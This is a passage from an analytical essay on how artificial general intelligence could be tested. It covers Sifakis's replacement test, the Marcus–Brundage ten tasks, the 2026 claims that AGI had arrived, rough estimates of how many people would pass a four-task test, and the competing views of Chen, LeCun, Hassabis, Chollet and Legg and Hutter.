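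The strangest condition is that the candidate must have a human form, with two arms, ten fingers, a nose and 32 mechanical teeth, because actors need faces and footballers need two feet. Masks and clothing would keep most examiners from knowing whether the candidate was a machine, and inspectors would check that nobody was controlling it remotely. Requiring a human body makes the comparison with people direct, but it excludes all software-only systems without testing them and, read strictly, would also exclude a person who had lost a leg.

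### Replacing one worker at a time

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at Université Grenoble Alpes, provides a template in place of a list. In the replacement test, which Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, presents as a generalisation of the Turing test, the question is whether one system can take over a task from another. Let $S_2$ be the present holder of the job and $S_1$ the candidate. The context $C$ is everything around them, such as the roads and traffic rules for a driver. Each possible situation is an input $t$, and the success criterion $P$ says whether what the system does in that situation is acceptable. Then $S_1$ can replace $S_2$ if, for every $t$,

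$$P\big(t,\,C[S_2](t)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(t,\,C[S_1](t)\big).$$

The new system must succeed wherever the old one does. In Sifakis's driving example, an input is a starting position, a speed and a destination, and the output is the path the car takes. The criterion covers collisions and congestion.

This is more exact than anything in the other proposals, and it has two less obvious consequences. Suppose a human driver crashes in ten out of a thousand scenarios and a machine in only one. If the human handles the scenario in which the machine crashes, the machine fails the test, although most passengers would prefer it. The machine is also allowed to fail wherever the human does, so the test is easier to pass when the human is a bad driver. Comparing overall success rates would avoid both results but give a weaker guarantee.

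The formula also covers every possible input. As Sifakis points out, testing can refute such a claim by finding a counterexample, but no finite number of trials can prove it. Engineers can't prove it by analysing a neural network's design either, at least with the methods he describes. He also admits that there may be no rigorous criterion $P$ for tasks such as teaching or writing. A criterion for bringing up a child would be even harder to define, since two competent parents can disagree about what a good outcome is.

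Sifakis allows the definition to cover a set of tasks, each with its own criterion. The four-task test then becomes four replacement tests, in which the same $S_1$ takes over from a pilot, a student, a business owner and a parent. This leaves a loophole, because the context $C$ differs from task to task and includes the equipment that connects the system to its surroundings. An engineer could move the flying expertise out of $S_1$ and into $C$ and still truthfully report that $S_1$ stayed the same throughout. The single-system condition therefore needs a rule about how much of the skill the context may contain.

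### Ten tasks for a bet

A bet needs a list that outsiders can check, because someone has to decide who won. The same is true of the AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks:

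1. Watch a new mainstream film without having read about it, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer the same kind of questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
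4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a user who is no expert. Gluing existing libraries together doesn't count.
7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize calibre, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
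8. Write screenplays of Oscar calibre, again with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, on the same condition.
10. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Success at eight of the ten tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. An ordinary adult could do the first two tasks and, with some practice, probably the next two. Writing the brief takes a lawyer, the program a programmer, and the formal proofs a mathematician. Very few novelists, screenwriters or scientists do work at the level of tasks seven to nine, but a system must succeed at one or more of these three to reach eight.

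Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level, and accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts. The objection is right if the list is meant to define AGI, because AGI is supposed to match people and almost no one could meet this standard. But Marcus and Brundage chose the threshold to provide strong evidence of AGI. A system that wrote a prize-worthy novel and also did seven other things on the list would be hard to dismiss as narrow, whereas one that managed only six might still be general. The list works as a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that a system is not AGI.

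The list is also narrower than it looks. A system could do all ten tasks without a body, and so without being able to do physical tasks such as making coffee. None of the tasks involves looking after anyone or controlling something in real time outside a game.

The tasks have also been public since 2024, so developers can practise them. Marcus and Brundage partly guard against this by requiring that the film, the novel and the game be new, much as Adams and colleagues wanted games that the developers had never seen. Developers would still know to work on films, novels and games. Andrew Ng proposes that a judge design several days of remote work and keep it secret until the test starts. Developers would then not know which specific tasks to prepare for, and their best preparation would be to make the system more widely capable. Ng compares the judge's freedom to that in the original Turing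 test, where the judge may ask anything.

Keeping the tasks secret makes results harder to compare. If one system trains as a call-centre operator and another has to organise a conference, their results don't show which is better, and either might have failed the other's task. The outcome also depends on one judge's imagination. Several judges, each with a different task, would help with both problems, though every trial of Ng's test already takes days.

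### September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the newsletter Stratechery that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, possibly with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived, and mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Nvidia makes those chips, so Huang was also praising his own company's product.

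Marcus had already answered Brockman on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), calling the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and was delighted that Astra appeared to build them. But Marcus wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was or how the system worked, and that enthusiasts had got early access while sceptics had not. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and ended by suggesting that it be tried on the ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

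That last remark was a little too harsh about Astra's performance on at least two of the tasks. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These puzzles take the same kind of skill as playing "almost any new video game", though doing well on them doesn't complete that task. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced within days, is an instance of the tenth task. One proof, however hard, doesn't establish that Astra could formalise an arbitrary one, and the dispute over that task is now mostly about this requirement.

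Marcus was blunter with Huang, saying he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. Forrester, which quotes the reply, agrees that the announcement sounded more like marketing than measurement. It also criticises Marcus for falling back on the ten tasks after helping to write a definition of AGI based on separate abilities. This criticism has some force, because someone who supports both standards has to say which one decides when a model meets only one of them.

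The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, published the most systematic response on 10 September. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage tasks. It also listed benchmarks for domains outside text, including learning to play games, autonomous robots in open-ended surroundings, automated scientific discovery and self-driving cars.

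Astra's results cover reasoning, browsing, using a computer, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, all of which happen on a screen. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Its scores were lower on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs (72.6%), and on AutomationBench (41.4%). Percentages from different tests are not strictly comparable, but this pattern is roughly what Marcus predicted. Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with checkable answers, fits the prediction less well.

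Many of the older proposed tests have no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it, the AGI Society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model can reasonably be expected to do what its predecessors did, but for Astra this is an untested assumption. Other dimensions of general intelligence that researchers have proposed had no direct evaluation. The comparison therefore shows that the people who announced AGI had not tried most of what the field had suggested, though not that Astra would fail the classic tests.

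Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is close to Nilsson's employment test, but with a higher pass mark. GDPval is OpenAI's sample of such work. In late October the news site EconoTimes pointed out that the company had reported no GDPval result for Astra.

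## The reply that no single person passes the test either

Most people would fail the four-task test too, because few can fly an aircraft. Ryan's *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025* reports that the United States had 887,519 active pilots at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Excluding the 370,286 student pilots leaves 517,233. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025) gives 73.1 million people under 18 in 2024 and 61.2 million aged 65 or over, who made up 18.0% of the population. That implies a population of about 340 million, including about 267 million adults. Roughly one adult in 516 is therefore a qualified pilot.

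Degrees are far more common. Community College Daily's *DataPoints* (2025) reports from Census data that 23.7% of people aged 25 or over have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and another 14.9% have a master's or higher. The nearest official figure for running a business is self-employment. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Level* (2026) puts the number of self-employed people with incorporated businesses at 6.9 million in December 2025, and a companion series from the bureau counts another 9.7 million with unincorporated businesses. In a 2014 survey by the U.S. Census Bureau, 68.7% of women and 59.2% of men aged 15 or over had at least one biological child.

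| Task | Nearest official figure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fly an aircraft | Active pilots, excluding students | 0.194% |
| Earn a degree | Bachelor's degree or higher | 38.6% |
| Run a business | Self-employed | 6.23% |
| Raise a child | Has a biological child | 64.1% |

Assume that the four are independent, so that knowing someone is a pilot tells you nothing about whether they have a degree. The share of adults with all four is then the product:

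$$0.00194 \times 0.386 \times 0.0623 \times 0.641 \approx 0.00003.$$

That is about one adult in 33,000, or 8,000 people in the whole country.

The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong. Flying lessons are expensive, so degrees and businesses are presumably more common among pilots than among adults in general. If both were twice as common, the number of people who pass would rise to about 32,000. It cannot exceed 517,233, the number of pilots. Even if every pilot had a degree, a business and a child, more than 99.8% of adults would fail.

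The figures are rough in other ways too. The parent share is probably a little high, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *While Share of Younger Women Without Children Increased, More Women Had Children* (2025) shows that childlessness rose between 2014 and 2024 among women in every age group except 45 to 50. The parent share also leaves out adoptive parents and includes fathers who live with none of their children. The self-employment figure leaves out anyone who sold a firm last year and includes freelancers who have never hired anybody. The FAA's *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* counts only pilots with a valid medical certificate, so it leaves out people who used to fly. Better data would change the total, but passing would still be very rare.

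On the achievement reading, then, hardly anyone is generally intelligent. Women are slightly more likely than men to hold a degree (40.1% against 37.1%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025)) and more likely to be parents, but only about 8% of qualified pilots are women, so most of the people who pass would be men. That imbalance reflects who takes flying lessons, not who is generally intelligent. The readiness reading also excludes most people, because a person who has never had a flying lesson can't land an aircraft tomorrow.

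### Who could learn all four

The calculation counts what people have done, which depends on money, interest and time as well as ability. Most adults who aren't pilots have presumably never tried to learn to fly. If passing means being able to learn these things, someone who has never sat in a cockpit can still pass.

This lets most people pass the test, but not all. A blind person can't get the medical certificate that the FAA requires of every aeroplane pilot, and nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. About 14% of American adults went to college but didn't earn a degree, some for lack of money and some, presumably, because they found the work too hard.

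Suppose 90% of people could learn each of the four tasks. If these abilities were independent, only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ could learn all four. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be closer to 90%, but at least one person in ten would still not count as generally intelligent under the test. A defender of the test has to relax it, perhaps by making allowances for missing senses or by requiring most tasks of this kind instead of all four.

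Other writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same limits of individual people. Some argue that if an ordinary person has general intelligence, AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard, and that today's AI already meets this one. Others argue that people don't have general intelligence either.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In 2023, several years before the current models, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, reached the first conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable compared with later computers, but engineers could program it for many kinds of calculation, which earlier machines did not allow. They expected people to look back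 on ChatGPT in the same way, as a poor but real example of AGI.

They described five kinds of generality. The models cover almost any topic that people have written about online, perform many different tasks, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. The fifth kind, instructability, matters most to the argument. A user can describe a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempts it without retraining. One task they mention is finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A narrow system, by contrast, can do only what its engineers planned for, even if they planned for several tasks.

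But the claim covers only information tasks that people can state in ordinary language and whose results they can measure. That excludes landing an aircraft and most of raising a child. The comparison with ENIAC is also too favourable to the chatbots. A programmable computer can do a harder calculation if it has enough time and memory, but nothing guaranteed that a 2023 chatbot could run a business if it had longer to think.

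Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept part of the reasoning behind the four-task test. They agree that passing a law exam shows less about a model than about a person, because developers often tune models to such questions. But they reject what they call prescriptive criticism, which demands that a system both pass a test and be built in a particular way. In their view, a good test should be enough, and if it isn't, someone should improve the test.

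The complaint about purpose-built solutions is prescriptive in this sense. They would stop inspecting how the builders solved the four tasks and add a fifth that nobody had prepared for. Like Ng's secret tasks, this works best when the task is short. They also break their own rule, since they distinguish narrow systems from general ones partly by whether engineers trained them explicitly for each task.

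Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warn about all-or-nothing scoring. If a test consists only of arithmetic with five-digit numbers, small models get everything wrong and large ones get most of it right. With shorter sums and marks for partly correct answers, the same models improve gradually with size. The four-task test could likewise make steady progress look like a breakthrough. If a system's chance of success at each task rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. This is one reason Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a single verdict.

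### What Chen and colleagues leave out of the definition

A more confident version of the claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes and called the evidence clear. The four academics work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then reject several requirements that people tend to add to it.

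Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lists four things that general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a mind that works like a human one, and abilities beyond the human level. The first two are not required because no individual has either. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

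On this argument, the four-task test combines the achievements of several people and requires a machine to match them all. This is a good objection if the test requires having done all four tasks, but a much weaker one if it requires only the ability to learn them, because most people could learn most of them.

Chen and colleagues sort the positive evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first, the Turing test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. Other researchers at the same university had found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second, expert tier includes gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman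 tier is for revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third was unnecessary because hardly any person reaches it either. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced seven months later, is a plausible candidate for the third.

The tiers mostly measure difficulty, whereas the four tasks were chosen to differ in kind. A system can progress from conversation to olympiad mathematics to a famous proof while working only with text. Each step is impressive, but none is much evidence about whether the system could keep a café open through a bad winter.

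### Hawking, the oracle and the radio alien

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that a language model can't be generally intelligent because it has no body, calling it an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if we knew it only by radio, and would do the same for a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

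Philosophers discussing the article on Daily Nous thought this argument was too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the cognitive tasks humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the radio alien may be very intelligent and still lack AGI as the article defines it. Will Conner similarly complained that the examples show intelligence, when the claim was about general intelligence. He added that people who think embodiment matters usually have in mind the need to act, get feedback and adapt, which Hawking did all his life. The essay *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another change of terms, from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

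Hawking is a serious problem for the four-task test. He earned a doctorate and had three children, but for most of his life he could not have learned to fly an aircraft by hand. If passing the test is necessary for general intelligence, one of the best-known physicists of his time was not generally intelligent. Flying therefore can't be strictly necessary for an individual. But his case doesn't show that a machine is general when all the evidence for its generality comes from text, because Hawking's body limited only what he could do with his judgement, and we had plenty of evidence of that judgement.

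Chen and colleagues similarly argue that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Current models seldom act unless somebody sets them a task, but the Oracle of Delphi, if it really had answered every question correctly, would have been intelligent without ever starting a conversation. Conner replied that a general intelligence plausibly has to form new goals in new situations. Running a business and raising a child both depend on this. An oracle could tell a parent what to do about a child who has stopped eating lunch at school, but only if the parent had noticed and thought to ask. Defenders of the oracle who say that noticing isn't part of intelligence would have to accept that a system could be generally intelligent and still be unable to do either task.

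### Good results for the wrong reasons

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence. Developers train models on material close to the tests, and the models do worse when conditions change slightly. In medical studies that the paper cites, models kept giving correct answers after researchers had removed key information from the question, which suggests that the models had never depended on it. Other small changes made the models unreliable.

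Their best example compares people and language models judging the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or refuse to judge, while the models gave firm answers, even when the material included statements that the evidence was uncertain. A pilot who can't see the runway, or a parent with a feverish baby, needs to recognise when the evidence isn't good enough. Scoring only correct answers would not reveal that a model lacks this ability. The study dates from 2025, though, and newer models may hedge more.

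The reply's other evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and surveys in which few firms report meaningful returns. Low returns may only show that firms reorganise slowly, and Chen and colleagues had already argued that profitability is a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down AI's mathematics as rapid search through known techniques, based on isolated problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This view has become much harder to defend since the Navier–Stokes solution.

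They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and never success on a fixed set of tasks. This fits Ben Goertzel's usage but not Mark Gubrud's earlier usage, from 1997, which allowed a system to lack any competence its job did not require. Marcus's ten tasks are also a fixed list, although several specify new material.

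A broader version of the objection would also count against the four-task test. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the Daily Nous discussion that behaviour alone can never establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table, listing a suitable reply to every possible input, could hold any conversation without understanding a word. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we already know that a human brain produced that behaviour. Maudlin compared this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know it might be a skilful imitation.

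Maudlin is right that a system's origin is relevant evidence, and the complaint about purpose-built solutions depends on the same point. But the look-up table shows only that good behaviour without intelligence is possible. A table that covered eighteen years of a child's life would be impossibly large, so a machine that raised a child well would have to work some other way. Maudlin answers that language models are unintelligent systems of a manageable size, but this assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

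Chen and colleagues assume that humans are general. They set aside the view that no human is, calling it "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran singled out this step as the important one. In the same month, one of the best-known people in AI was an author of a paper defending the view that no human is general.

### The claim that people aren't general either

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had been saying this for some time. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told a conference in Paris that AGI is a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized", and that his team at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. He makes the full argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

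Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things. The other is that a person can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They argue that both reasons define generality by what humans do and then credit humans with having it. Their favourite example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever. Programs that play far better than he does now run on ordinary computers and are not especially hard to write. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Humans are bad at chess, but we miss this because we compare ourselves with one another.

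In the four-task argument, being "general" requires only ordinary competence, so chess doesn't count against people's generality, though it is good evidence that they aren't the best at everything. Fast Company (2025) reports the same objection from other researchers, who say that someone can fall short of the best possible performance and still be a generalist, especially compared with a calculator.

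The paper also argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. For example, a program might have to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, where every possible string is equally likely. For each string that continues with a one, another is identical up to that point but continues with a zero, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only if some strings are more likely than others and it is suited to those. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a learner with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, because the amount left for each would approach zero.

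This rules out a system that is good at everything, but it is a weak argument against one that is good at these four tasks. Flying, studying, running a business and raising a child all involve the same physics and the same kind of people, so some of what a learner gets from one task can help with another. According to the paper itself, learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure, though the tasks can also interfere with one another.

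Its practical conclusion is that engineers should build the strongest specialists they can and combine them where necessary. Its example is AlphaFold, a program designed only to predict the shapes of proteins. A system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would probably do both worse than two specialists, unless it divided itself internally into specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a patchwork of specialists, which counts as cheating under the four-task argument, and they see no need for the single-system condition.

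### A replacement that asks for more

In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't, though they don't define "useful". They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. They argue that definitions listing what a system must do lead to an endless list of tests, while a definition based on learning includes its own measure.

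The proposal is much closer to the four-task test than its rhetoric suggests. A system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task can learn to exceed them at flying, studying, running a business and raising a child. SAI therefore includes the test, if the test is read as requiring only the ability to learn these tasks, and raises the standard from ordinary competence to superhuman performance. Goldfeder and colleagues do reject the word "general", the human level as a target, and the idea that one undivided system should do every task.

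They answer the charge that this is only about words by saying that how a field defines its goal affects what people build. That is reasonable, because researchers who think "general" means "human" may overlook useful things that no person can do. But it gives no reason to think people would fail the test when it is read as being about learning.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, two months before the paper, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that the concept is "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he considers brains and today's large AI models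 to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Hassabis therefore thinks that brains and these models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun's side replied in the paper that real people never have enough. A short calculation supports this. Take a rule that gives a yes or no answer based on $n$ yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in $2^n$ ways, and the rule needs an answer for each, so there are

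$$2^{2^n}$$

possible rules, and storing an arbitrary one takes $2^n$ bits of memory. With only 60 facts that is already more than a billion billion bits. People can learn only a minute fraction of all possible rules, as Goldfeder and colleagues say.

The calculation is correct, but it has almost no bearing on the four tasks, because nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. A pilot's decision to abandon a landing depends on more than 60 facts, yet instructors can teach it in an afternoon because the facts follow patterns.

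Hassabis's argument from Turing machines doesn't settle much either, because it also applies to an ordinary laptop. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and could in principle run whatever program would fly an aircraft or manage a firm, but nobody thinks a new laptop is generally intelligent. Easwaran had a related doubt about Chen and colleagues. A universal machine can imitate any other machine by running its program, though usually more slowly, and the intelligence may then belong to the program.

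Hassabis made a better argument in his answer about chess. People may play chess badly, but they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His argument is close to the point about falcons and whales, and like the four-task test, it concerns what people have actually learned to do.

The two men disagreed less than they appeared to in the exchange. In a follow-up, LeCun said he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level", according to *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash*. Neither accepted that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, and LeCun denied that language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

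### Strange intelligence

The first conclusion is that AI is at or above the human level, while the sceptics think it is below. Both views rely on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising blunders, reject that scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are a great many of both, a system can be ahead in some and behind in others, with no fact about which is smarter overall.

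Whether a machine outscores a person can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Say a machine scores 10 for its degree and 3 for looking after a child, while a person scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, both average 6.5. If the degree counts double, the machine leads by 7.7 to 6.3. If childcare counts double, the person leads by 6.7 to 5.3. The four-task test avoids weights by requiring a pass in everything, which amounts to judging each candidate by its worst result. This choice is defensible, but it favours candidates with an even spread of abilities, as people tend to have on tasks that people picked.

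A single result, whether a bizarre failure or a brilliant success, therefore doesn't show whether a system has general intelligence. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, and an image classifier will then confidently mislabel it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the classifier was responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They compare its errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody counts as evidence against human intelligence.

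The comparison with illusions is fair for isolated mistakes on a test, but it is a weaker excuse for mistakes made in a whole undertaking, such as raising a child. Optical illusions rarely kill anyone, because people have learned where their eyes mislead them. Pilots train to trust their instruments over their sense of balance in cloud. Neither a machine with unfamiliar blind spots nor the people supervising it have had the chance to develop such workarounds. If the machine mistakes a sleeping child for a pile of laundry once in ten years, that may reveal little about its general intelligence and still be a decisive reason not to let it look after children.

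Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also conflicts to some extent with the general factor in language models' benchmark scores, which looks very much like a single scale. They can reply that those benchmarks are similar to one another.

### What survives

If Chen and colleagues are right, passing the four-task test can't be necessary for general intelligence, because flying by hand needs a body and running a business needs initiative, and they consider neither essential. A defender could test judgement alone, but a system that only gives advice has not flown an aircraft or raised a child. The critics of Chen and colleagues give the test more support, because they want evidence from long, open-ended work in the real world, which the four tasks would provide. Maudlin, however, would not accept even four successes without knowing what produced them.

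Supporters of the test can defend it against the claim that people are specialised by no longer calling the result "general" and describing it instead as the ability to learn some important human tasks. They would then lose the single-system condition and most of their objection to patchworks. They can keep the condition and the objection if they side with Hassabis, provided they base their argument on what people have learned in practice and not on Turing machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows the four tasks as separate entries in a profile with no pass mark.

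Blind people and Stephen Hawking are counterexamples to the strict version of the test, whichever of these views is right. A revised version that avoids this problem would require a general system to be able to learn most of the large, varied tasks that most people can learn, with the same allowances for equipment and disability that people get. It wouldn't specifically require flying aircraft, but it would be harder to apply because someone would have to decide what counts as "most".

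## The view that speed of learning matters more than tasks completed

If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it. The example comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who had earlier proposed the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Anyone who thinks Kasparov is more intelligent, even though Deep Blue won, is judging them by what each could do with an unfamiliar game. If that is the right way to judge, a list of completed tasks can't show general intelligence, because it leaves out how the system gained the ability to do them.

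### How to buy a skill

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, made the fullest case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying data.

An engineer can give a program skill through knowledge by working out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and coding the method. The program then answers those questions correctly, but only the engineer has used intelligence. A developer can also provide skill through data, by recording a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and having the program look up the stored situation closest to the present one. With unlimited data this would work for any video game, but a program built for one game still couldn't play another.

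Real systems are more sophisticated than that, but some have had the same weakness. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities they could also have used to learn other things. Chollet uses this to answer the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something. The critics had assumed that chess requires general abilities because people need them to play it, and then found that a machine could play without them. In his view, skill at a task demonstrates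 intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new things.

The four-task test is open to this objection, as is any list of tasks that builders know in advance. A longer list would take more work to prepare for, but the objection would still apply. Secret tasks, such as Andrew Ng's, would avoid it.

### Legg and Hutter's infinite list

Legg and Hutter deal with the problem by including every possible task. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which wins half the time. A more intelligent agent also keeps track of the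 results, in case the coins are biased.

The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

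Some such weighting is necessary because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58, which would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

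Nobody can compute the score, because it depends on finding the shortest program that describes each environment. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that approximations can approach the true value, but you never know how close they are. Other researchers have built more practical tests on similar lines. AGI Society lists one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents of very different speeds.

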